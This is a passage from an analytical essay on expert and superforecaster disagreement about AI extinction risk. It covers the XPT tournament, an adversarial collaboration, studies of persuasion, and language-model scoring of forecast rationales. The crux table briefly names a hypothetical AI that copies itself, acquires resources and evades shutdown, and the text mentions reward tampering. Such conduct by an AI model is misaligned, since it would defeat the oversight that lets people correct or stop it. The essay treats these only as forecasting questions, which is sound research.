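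However, activity is an imperfect measure of exposure to opposing arguments. The superforecasters and experts met only in the third stage, after months of forecasting. One participant recalled that people were putting in less effort by then, and that the organisers no longer required forum posts, though they had in the first team stage. Another had never known a comment thread to change minds the way a conversation could, and had wanted to set up calls. Someone could have been very active early on, among people who mostly agreed with them, and contributed little after the two groups met. Comparing updates between stages would also mix the effect of meeting the other group with the effect of fatigue.

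The tournament collected forecasts before and after each stage, but it had no comparison group that spent the same months without discussion. A comment's presence on the platform also doesn't show that a given teammate read it. No published analysis appears to link coded argument categories, or the quality of rationales, to individual participants' updates in the XPT. Morris planned to analyse the five million words to see which arguments were associated with accuracy, not which ones changed forecasts.

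An analysis of updates would treat each person's answer to one question at one stage as a single observation. For each, the researchers would calculate the change in the logarithm of the odds, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as one from 10% to 18%. They would then estimate something like this:

change in log odds = effect of the stage + effect of each argument read + pull of the team's median + error

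The stage term accounts for news that reached everyone, and the term for the pull of the median accounts for conformity. Each argument's estimated effect is then the average difference between people who read it and similar people who didn't. The researchers could check their results on the question about asteroids and other natural causes. If reading about AI systems that tamper with their own rewards seems to raise people's forecasts on that question, the model is measuring something other than the argument's effect, such as a team's general pessimism.

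Hadshar's extracts come from nine teams, and a team with an AI expert who explained reward tampering well probably heard that expert's other arguments too. If the only record of exposure is which team a person was in, nine teams are too few to separate the effect of one argument from that of another. Logs of who opened which comment would help a great deal, as would asking participants, at the time of each update, which comment prompted it.

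Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who wanted the tournament to concentrate on cruxes, gave one of the few accounts of an argument that changed someone's mind. He tried to persuade superforecasters who suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, but he mostly failed to get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. One person, however, was mystified by how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect, and the person came to imagine that the problem might be solvable.

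McCluskey doesn't mention whether the person's forecast changed. He suspected that the person had similar objections they never described, which would explain why the success was so limited. If a forecaster sees several independent obstacles to dangerous AI, each with a 50% chance of holding, persuading them to dismiss one doubles their forecast. McCluskey would have had to do this for three obstacles to close an eightfold gap, and he could only address the ones people told him about.

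He was not very impressed by the updates that did occur. He saw little sign that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't, and wondered whether most of the changes were "the blind leading the blind".

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

FRI's follow-up in April and May 2023 addressed many of the complaints about the XPT. It was an adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

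The organisers chose the sceptics from XPT participants who had put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and who stood out for good rationales and a collaborative manner. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to answer above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because of this selection, the two groups were further apart than usual and more willing to talk.

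Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls, and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

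| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. In log odds, it shrank by only about 8%. The odds implied by the concerned group's median were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end.

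Most of this movement probably had little to do with rationales. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were beginning to react. One had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition, and one gave no reason. The sixth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, which is the clearest case of an update on a consideration from the debate. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly, although their mean fell.

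The project had no comparison group either, so it can't show what the same people would have forecast if they had spent April and May 2023 just reading the news. Regression to the mean is less of a concern, because the organisers picked the sceptics based on forecasts from 2022 and then took a fresh initial forecast. Any drift back from an unusually low answer had probably happened before the project began.

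The participants understood each other's arguments reasonably well. In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' lists for the concerned view closely resembled the concerned group's own, and vice versa, so the sceptics had very likely heard the case for concern. However, people can list an argument without appreciating its strength, and some in each group still thought the others had misunderstood them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

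### Looking for the question that would settle it

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each, and about an hour on each of four further questions. For every crux, they estimated how likely it was and what they would forecast for 2100 if it happened. Some of the median answers follow.

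| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
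| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

The question that did the most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would find all three abilities in a leading model. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair under the pseudonyms Blake, a sceptic whose forecast was 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned forecaster at 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening their disagreement. If they didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.20% and Yael would fall to 19.4%.

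To calculate the expected gap, the researchers needed a single probability that the abilities would be found. They combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gave about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 percentage points, compared with 22.7 at the start. (The rounded figures above give 21.7.) So a leading short-term crux would be expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

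A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her forecast in a particular direction. If Yael expected the evidence to lower her forecast on average, she should lower it now. Using her own 31.5% probability for the crux, her expected forecast after it resolves is still 22.9%. The gap closes in expectation only because the calculation uses the combined probability of 22%, which is lower than hers. This in effect assumes that Yael is somewhat too pessimistic about what evaluators will find, and that she will revise her forecast when she sees their findings.

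The same principle limits how much any sceptic can expect to change. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance that it will later rise above 1%, because that would imply a current forecast above 0.1%. Sceptics who expected to learn almost nothing by 2030 may therefore not have been stubborn. They named events that would raise their forecasts tenfold, but thought those events unlikely.

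People's predictions about their own updates were also unreliable. Participants were asked how they would update if, by 2030, there were two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said they would raise their forecast to 37%. On a version that participants considered for an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their unconditional forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them later lowered their forecasts because of the political response to AI.

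### Persuasion outside the tournament

Small updates aren't necessarily a bad sign. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020, using earlier geopolitical tournaments, that people who revised their forecasts often and in small steps were more accurate than those who revised rarely and in large ones. Questions in those tournaments usually resolved within months, and news kept arriving in the meantime. An equally careful forecaster in the XPT could have found almost nothing new to update on for a question about 2100. The finding gives no reason to expect a good forecaster to jump from 0.38% to 3% after reading one rationale, but it doesn't show that leaving the forecast unchanged was right.

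A public event at Harvard in March 2026 shifted estimates much more than either FRI project did. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

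The people who had heard least about the subject changed their forecasts most. Of the 15 who had heard "a little", 60% raised their forecasts and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 32 who had heard "a great deal", 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their forecasts, and two lowered them. This suggests that arguments have much less effect on people who already know them, which could help explain why the XPT's AI experts didn't change their forecasts.

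The survey is weaker evidence about the superforecasters. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when a persuasive talk may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand. They had no comparison group, and audience members may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Respondents also chose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both fall into that range, so the survey could not have detected a shift from one to the other.

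The Harvard survey can't show which arguments worked. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) come closer in *Change My View?*, which studies a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to anyone who changes it. Their collection contains 3,051 posts and more than 290,000 comments. They cut discussions off at a random point and had a language model estimate whether the poster would eventually award a badge. They also used a model to code the replies for ten strategies, then tested whether including the strategies improved the predictions.

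Conceding points or offering compromises was associated with more badges (coefficient +0.86), as was building empathy (+0.39). Challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48) were associated with fewer. Logical reasoning and evidence had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.16). These coefficients can't be read directly as changes in the odds of a badge, because the effect of each strategy in the model depends on the language model's estimate.

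These results don't show that logic puts people off, because the way a discussion is going may affect which arguments people use. Someone may concede a point because the discussion is already going well, and may turn to data when the other person won't change their mind. The language model's estimates were supposed to account for this, but even after adjustment they scored slightly worse than the study's simple reference forecast. The badge is also an imprecise measure, since posters award it for qualifying an opinion as well as for abandoning it. Unlike XPT participants, who had asked to forecast, people who post on the forum have asked to have their minds changed.

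The study by Freeborn and colleagues is mainly a reason to code how people in the XPT argued as well as what they argued. A team in which superforecasters granted that progress was fast before questioning the rest of the argument might have changed its forecasts more than a team whose members rebutted each other. But tone is unlikely to fully explain why forecasts changed so little. In 2023, FRI's moderators steered people towards collaboration and most participants were satisfied with the other group, yet the forecasts hardly changed.

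### Why the groups stayed apart

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for support for what they already thought, and two findings fit this. Strong proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, where the outcomes would soon show any error. They also overestimated others' long-range forecasts, so learning the true figures should have lowered their own forecasts a little.

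Neither finding is decisive. A person who believes that AI will be dangerous in 2060 but fairly ordinary in 2024 would also give extreme forecasts only for the long run. The finding about others' forecasts concerns the strong proponents, so it can't explain why the superforecasters didn't raise their own. I suspect that both sides did some searching for evidence that confirmed their views, because most people do, but the published results don't show how much of the gap this explains.

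Unbiased people can keep disagreeing if they start from different assumptions. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who have the same prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree about a probability. The XPT's participants evidently had different priors. Freeborn's earlier work, which the Reddit study summarises, found that the same evidence can make even fully rational people disagree more if their background beliefs differ.

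Two forecasters can understand each other's reasoning and still update in opposite directions. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, participants estimated what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change. Vincent, who was concerned, would go up to 60%, because growth on that scale would show that AI had become very powerful. Stella, who was also concerned, would fall to 1%. The question counted only production under human control, so she took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

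Some of the differences go beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants more often started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. In the XPT, people's forecasts for different risks were also correlated, which Karger thinks may reflect beliefs about how fragile the world is. A rationale about AI alignment won't do much to change those beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute says personality may matter too, since the sceptics met more deadlines and put in more hours, but it hasn't tested this.

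The idea that everyone already knew the arguments fits the concerned participants better than the sceptics. Many of the concerned participants worked on the subject, and the collaboration's reading list was for the sceptics. McCluskey thought some of the superforecasters had got their picture of AI from headlines. They should have had the most to learn in 2022, like the newcomers at Harvard, but they barely changed their forecasts. By the time of the collaboration the sceptics knew the arguments well, so its results can't show how they would have responded on first hearing them.

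Mutual distrust has more direct support. For each group, the most informative event by 2030 was a change of mind among its own kind of expert. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters became much more worried, but wouldn't change it if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. The concerned group would respond to both, though far more to the alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that good new evidence had appeared, which is reasonable if their trust is justified.

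In the XPT, each group could have learned from the other's forecasts even without accepting any of its arguments. If both groups had weighted the two medians equally, by taking the geometric mean of the odds, they would have ended up at about 1.1%. Instead they stayed near 0.38% and 3%, which suggests that each gave the other's judgement very little weight. Neither group had a much better claim to deference based on short-run accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants didn't have those results in 2022, when superforecasters could point to their records and experts to their knowledge of the field.

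## Testing whether better rationales come with better forecasts

Neither group in the XPT had a much better short-run record, so a reader choosing between 0.38% and 3% might try to judge which group reasoned better. This would help only if people who write better rationales also make better forecasts. Researchers have tested that mainly on geopolitical questions, which resolve soon enough to compare thousands of rationales with what happened.

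### Scoring a forecast against the crowd

Brier scores alone are a poor measure of skill, because anyone can score close to zero on a question whose answer is already obvious. Researchers can allow for this by comparing each forecast with what the crowd thought at the time:

accuracy = (crowd's forecast − outcome)² − (forecaster's forecast − outcome)²

A positive result means the forecaster beat the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives a ceasefire a 30% chance and one forecaster gives it 10%. If there is no ceasefire, the crowd scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.01, so the result is 0.08. If there is one, the crowd scores 0.49 and the forecaster 0.81, so the result is -0.32.

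One such result is very weak evidence about who was right. If the true chance was 10%, the forecaster would beat the crowd nine times in ten and gain 0.04 on average. If it was 30%, the forecaster would lose 0.04 on average but still beat the crowd seven times in ten. After 25 independent questions like this one, a forecaster who was right every time would have about a 90% chance of being ahead of the crowd, compared with about 9% for one who was wrong every time. Even a perfect measure of reasoning would therefore correlate only weakly with the accuracy of single forecasts, though it should correlate much better with a person's average accuracy over many questions.

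### Early studies of text and accuracy

The first studies mostly counted words. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, which a journal published in 2022 under another title, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues instead looked for two habits of thought. One was using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that gives a base rate. The other was dialectical complexity, or weighing opposing considerations.

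Their example of the first habit comes from a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range in summer 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Only the second forecaster gave a frequency that could support a rough probability.

To detect comparison classes automatically, the researchers trained a classifier on 100 pairs of rationales, each containing one with a comparison class and one without. Its cues included words such as "average", "last" and "year". They measured dialectical complexity with existing software. Among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, the correlation with accuracy was 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity. In a larger tournament between 2010 and 2015, the correlations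 were 0.32 and 0.28. In both tournaments, these measures predicted accuracy better than rationale length did.

The larger sample included superforecasters, who had training, worked in teams and wrote the longest rationales. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between superforecasters and other participants rather than the habits themselves. Other findings were less consistent between tournaments. For example, the use of tentative words such as "perhaps" correlated with accuracy at 0.17 in the 2019 tournament but only 0.03 in the earlier one.

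In one year of the larger tournament, forecasters also ticked a box if they thought they had used a comparison class. The classifier's results, based on what forecasters wrote, correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.33) than the ticks did (0.15). The two measures agreed poorly with each other (0.29).

Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, tested whether forecasters' written justifications could improve the crowd's answer. They trained a neural network on forecasts from the website Good Judgment Open, covering 441 yes-or-no questions and 96,664 justifications. Adding the text raised the share of days on which the network gave the right answer from 78.8% to 80.8%. But in the last quarter of the time a question was open, when more evidence was available, adding up the crowd's probabilities worked better than the network.

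Most of the benefit came from the hardest quarter of the questions. The best network, which also read the question, was right on 64% of days for these questions, compared with 29% for the simple method. It did worse than the simple method on the other three-quarters. But Kotamraju and Blanco defined the hardest questions as those that the simple methods got wrong, so almost any different method would have looked good on them.

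They also read 400 justifications from days on which their best network was wrong. They found no logical argument in 62.5% of the justifications for wrong predictions and 47.5% of those for correct ones.

None of these methods follows an argument from premise to conclusion. Górska, Lawrence and Reed (2024) came closer in *FORECAST2023*, mapping which statements support or conflict with each other in 120 forecasts from the 2019 tournament. Their annotators agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78), but the researchers left studying the link between argument structure and accuracy for later work.

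### Sixty patterns in 55,463 rationales

Language models let researchers look for patterns of reasoning that are hard to detect from individual words. In June 2026, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues introduced the Explanation Quality Markers in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. The markers are sixty patterns, each briefly defined in ordinary language. "Inside View", for example, means analysing only the current case without considering past events or precedent. For nearly every pattern, the researchers stated in advance whether they expected it to go with better or worse forecasts.

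The researchers tested the markers on the Good Judgment Project's data from the larger tournament in the earlier study, a geopolitical tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It produced 424,764 rationales, but many were stock phrases, and "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions. Half of those rationales were 35 words or shorter.

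The researchers gave GPT-4o each rationale together with the question, its resolution rules, the date and the person's forecast. The model scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partial or mixed) or 2 (clear), at a total cost of about $400. The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, including breaking a problem into parts and assessing a source's reliability. Among the remaining fifty patterns, causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%.

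The researchers then combined the scores into one number with LASSO, a form of regression that gives each pattern a weight and sets the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero. They divided the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four of them, and used those weights to predict accuracy on the fifth. They repeated this until they had a prediction for every forecast, so no forecast's composite score depended on the outcome of its own question. The weights they report for single forecasts give roughly this formula:

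composite = −0.045 + 0.023 × (text matches forecast) + 0.011 × (inevitable or impossible) − 0.019 × (extreme confidence) − 0.010 × (confirmation bias) + 15 smaller terms

Each pattern's score is measured in standard deviations from its average. A rationale that is one standard deviation above average on extreme confidence, and average on everything else, has a predicted accuracy 0.019 lower than that of an average rationale. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to predict people's average accuracy over a season.

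| | Single forecasts | A forecaster's season |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest positive weights | Text matches forecast (0.023); calls the outcome inevitable or impossible (0.011) | Text matches forecast (0.046); considers the time left (0.032); agrees with a teammate (0.025) |
| Strongest negative weights | Extreme confidence (−0.019); confirmation bias (−0.010) | Oversimplifies (−0.036); text doesn't match forecast (−0.031); inside view only (−0.027) |

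The weights are hard to interpret separately. If a forecaster calls an event impossible, the rationale could easily score on both "inevitable or impossible", which has a positive weight, and "extreme confidence", which has a negative one. Each weight describes a pattern's effect when all the others stay the same, which may rarely happen with patterns this similar.

The composite had a correlation with accuracy of 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. The older methods, which included the comparison-class classifier and more than a hundred word-based measures, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39. If the scores followed a bell curve, the composite's correlations would mean that the forecast with the higher composite was more accurate in about 56% of random pairs, and the forecaster with the higher composite in about 67%.

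Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found that the markers are much better for identifying weak work than for identifying the best. When they sorted single forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy then improved by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The pattern was similar for forecasters, though accuracy kept rising noticeably among the better ones. A very low composite score is a reason to doubt a forecast, but an excellent score is hardly better evidence of accuracy than a good one.

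A track record is still a better guide to a person's accuracy than the markers in their rationales. In a test on 990 forecasters, accuracy in the previous season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the current one, compared with 0.55 for the markers. For single forecasts, the markers did slightly better than the person's record (0.16 against 0.13). The main advantage of the markers is that researchers can apply them to a single rationale, even from someone with no track record.

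The researchers also tried using the markers to improve the crowd's forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty with the best scores. This worked best when they ranked people by their average composite. Ranking individual rationales did little, particularly when they took the median of the forecasts they kept, since the median already limits the influence of a few bad forecasts.

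### Whether people can tell

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared these ratings with the markers in 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings. They then repeated the comparison with data from a later experiment called Team Dynamics, in which participants rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts.

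| Correlation with accuracy | Markers, per forecast | People, per forecast | Markers, per forecaster | People, per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical tournament, last season | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Team Dynamics, 2025 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, the raters mostly recognised good and bad habits but gave them the wrong weights. They rated rationales higher for verifiable facts and lower for gut feeling, which was broadly correct. But they also strongly favoured long rationales, even though the square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with the ratings and −0.03 with accuracy. They paid almost no attention to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast once the researchers accounted for the other patterns. XPT participants voted on which of their teammates' explanations were most useful, so length may have helped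 them win prizes too.

The raters also disagreed with each other. When the researchers split the ratings into those above 3 and the rest, pairs of raters agreed 69% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.12. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether patterns were present, with a kappa of 0.56. However, the models had an easier task, because they were looking for sixty defined patterns, while each rater had to condense a ten-item checklist into a single judgement.

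The comparison in the first row has a more serious problem. The raters saw only the text, but GPT-4o's input also included the forecast. The marker with the largest positive weight depends on whether the two match, which the raters couldn't judge. If someone wrote that talks were very unlikely to resume and then forecast 60%, only GPT-4o could detect the contradiction. Some of the gap between 0.23 and 0.07 may therefore come from the extra information rather than better judgement of the reasoning. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison without the markers that depend on the forecast.

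The Team Dynamics experiment mainly tested whether the weights from the older tournament would work elsewhere. Its participants forecast quantities by giving a range of values, so the researchers had to reword five of the markers. They applied the weights unchanged to 42,809 new rationales, and the correlations fell only slightly from the original 0.19 and 0.51.

This result also answers an objection to the main study. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it probably covered many of the events that forecasters were predicting between 2011 and 2015. That information could have made the model more likely to rate a rationale as showing confirmation bias when the forecast had turned out wrong. The Team Dynamics questions resolved in summer 2025, so the training data couldn't have included their answers.

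In Team Dynamics, people's ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did, although length again strongly influenced the ratings (0.53). So the poor result in the tournament doesn't show that people are generally unable to recognise a good forecast from its rationale. The markers had a more consistent advantage in judging forecasters, which was clear in Team Dynamics, with 2,221 people, but uncertain in the tournament, with only 141.

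### Whether any of this applies to extinction

Researchers can't fit weights to the XPT's extinction questions, because those questions have no outcomes yet. Waiting until 2100 would hardly help. Forecasts will be scored only if AI has not caused extinction by then, and in that case a forecast of 0.38% will beat a crowd forecast of 3% by about 0.0009, roughly a ninetieth of the gain in the ceasefire example.

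The alternative is to use the weights from geopolitical forecasting. The Team Dynamics result is encouraging because the weights worked with new people, new questions and a different type of forecast. But those questions also resolved within months, and several of the markers could mean something different when the deadline is 78 years away.

The marker for considering the time left is one example. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues print a rationale from December 20, 2013, about whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster gave 2%, partly because time was running out, which is a good reason with eleven days to go. XPT team 337 also considered the time left, but argued that the 78 years until 2100 would allow AI to advance greatly. Both rationales could score the same on this marker, although nobody knows whether mentioning the deadline is associated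 with accuracy over such a long period.

The "Inside View" pattern is harder to apply. A forecaster who ignores precedent when predicting a missile launch has overlooked useful evidence. With AI, forecasters disagree about whether the relevant precedents are past technologies or the species that humans have driven to extinction. Someone who cited either would get credit for statistical reasoning. The researchers kept the patterns independent of subject matter so that they would work on any topic, so the patterns can't show which comparison is right.

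The markers may also favour forecasters who give low estimates of risk. "Speculative Terms", which covers words such as "could" and "might", has a negative weight, as does abstract reasoning. People who give high forecasts for extinction from AI have to describe something that has never happened, so they will probably use such language more often than people who expect the world to carry on much as before. In a short-run tournament, speculative language may have gone with less accurate forecasts because forecasters used it to argue for dramatic changes that didn't happen. If so, applying the same weights to the XPT would penalise high forecasts however well they were argued.

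Other markers should apply more widely. A contradiction between a rationale and its forecast is a mistake whatever the deadline, and readers can spot it before the outcome is known. Team 344, for example, argued for a 100% chance of AGI by 2050 while allowing for a disaster that would delay it. Extreme confidence also seems risky on a question where informed people disagree by a factor of eight.

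Researchers could partly test the markers on the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has analysed the forecasts on 38 resolved questions, and participants wrote reasons for those forecasts. If the markers predicted accuracy on these questions, researchers could be more confident that the markers work, at least for these people and subjects. They could then see what the high scorers in each group forecast for 2100. The averages would be noisy with so few questions, and success on questions about 2024 wouldn't prove that the markers work for 2100. A failure would be more informative because it would remove most of the reason to use the markers on the longer-range questions.

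### Scoring one XPT passage by hand

Hadshar quotes a team passage saying it would be "incredibly difficult", even for a superintelligent system, to track down and kill all but 5,000 people. A reader applying four of the definitions might score the passage as follows.

| Marker | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical Reasoning | 0 | The team cites no data or past disasters. |
| Inside View | 2 | It considers only what the AI would have to do. |
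| Extreme Confidence | 1 | "Incredibly difficult" is strong, but the team doesn't call extinction nearly impossible. |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | None | The team's members gave different forecasts, so there is no single number to compare. |

Another reader might reasonably give 0 for extreme confidence. "Inside View" has no weight in the formula for single forecasts, so the score of 2 wouldn't lower this passage's composite. It has a negative weight in the formula for forecasters, so someone who often wrote like this would score lower. They could make up the difference by adding facts, such as the share of people who survived the worst plagues in history, without changing their opinion of AI. None of the four markers covers the argument's main weakness, which is that an AI could kill people without tracking them down, as in team 338's oxygen example.

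The missing score matters most because this marker has the largest positive weight, both for single forecasts and for forecasters. Individual rationales would solve only part of the problem, because "incredibly difficult" fits a forecast of 0.38% but also 0.01% and arguably 3%. The marker can detect a mismatch when someone writes those words and forecasts 40%, but both groups' medians are far lower than that.

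Giving a language model only these four definitions would also be a mistake. When the researchers had GPT-4o score each pattern separately on a sample of 500 rationales, it gave 497 of them the highest possible score for a mismatch between text and forecast. This didn't happen when it was given all sixty definitions together. The model apparently needs the other patterns for contrast, so asking about a few patterns in isolation can't reproduce its scores.

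### Using the markers as a screen

The practical case for screening the XPT's rationales is fairly strong. At the $0.007 per rationale that the researchers paid, screening 20,000 short rationales would cost about $140. The markers suit this use because they are best at finding weak work, and they could reveal forecasters who borrowed their reasons or contradicted themselves. The XPT's text also has an advantage over later writing because forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so few participants could have had a chatbot improve their prose.

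That advantage won't apply to later collections. The RAND Forecasting Initiative already encourages forecasters to use language models on their rationales, and anyone who knows the markers could ask a model to add a base rate, an opposing consideration and a remark about the deadline. Some forecasters in the original tournament also had a reason to include these, because in its last season the organisers judged them by how well their rationales followed a checklist that covered base rates and other perspectives. But they had no language model to write the passages, and the weights may stop predicting accuracy once forecasters have one.

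One experiment in the original tournament suggests that training can change how forecasters write their rationales without making their forecasts more accurate. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters who had the training with 199 who didn't. The trained group wrote longer rationales, which contained more statistical reasoning and more facts even after the researchers adjusted for length. Yet over three seasons the two groups were almost equally accurate (−0.12 and −0.13 on a scale where higher is better). Earlier research had found that the training helped, and this sample may have been too small or varied to detect a modest benefit. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that teaching people to write this way makes them better forecasters.

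The effect of removing low-scoring rationales from the XPT would be hard to interpret. Suppose researchers drop the worst third and recalculate the median forecasts for extinction from AI. The medians will barely move if the weak rationales are spread evenly among high and low forecasts, but they will fall if most of them belong to people with high forecasts. A fall could mean that those people reasoned badly, or that the markers penalise the speculative language their position requires, and researchers would have no outcomes to check which was true.

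Researchers should therefore first check whether the composite is related to the forecasts within each group. If it is, they shouldn't use it to weight or remove anyone's forecast of extinction. They could still use the markers that flag contradictions between a rationale and its forecast, preferably while the tournament is running. If someone has written "almost impossible" beside a forecast of 15%, an organiser can then ask which they meant.

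## Comparing the arguments with what happened next

A forecaster's probability can be reasonable when the reason given for it is wrong, and vice versa. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The XPT's superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance. Events correctly given a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43, so this result alone can't show that the forecast was unreasonable in 2022. But if a superforecaster had written that language models would never produce a complete proof, the result would have proved that reason wrong. A forecaster can also give a high probability to something that does happen, but for the wrong reason.

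To check a reason against events, researchers have to word it so that some possible event would contradict it. "Deep learning has fundamental limits" is too vague to check until somebody names a limit. Researchers should also decide what would count for or against the claim before they look at the outcome, because anyone who knows the outcome can read a vague claim as right or wrong. They also need to ask how much the forecast depended on the claim. A forecaster with three separate reasons for doubt may hardly need to change the forecast if one proves wrong.

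### How the XPT's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, including questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. For four of the AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
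| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the IMO in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

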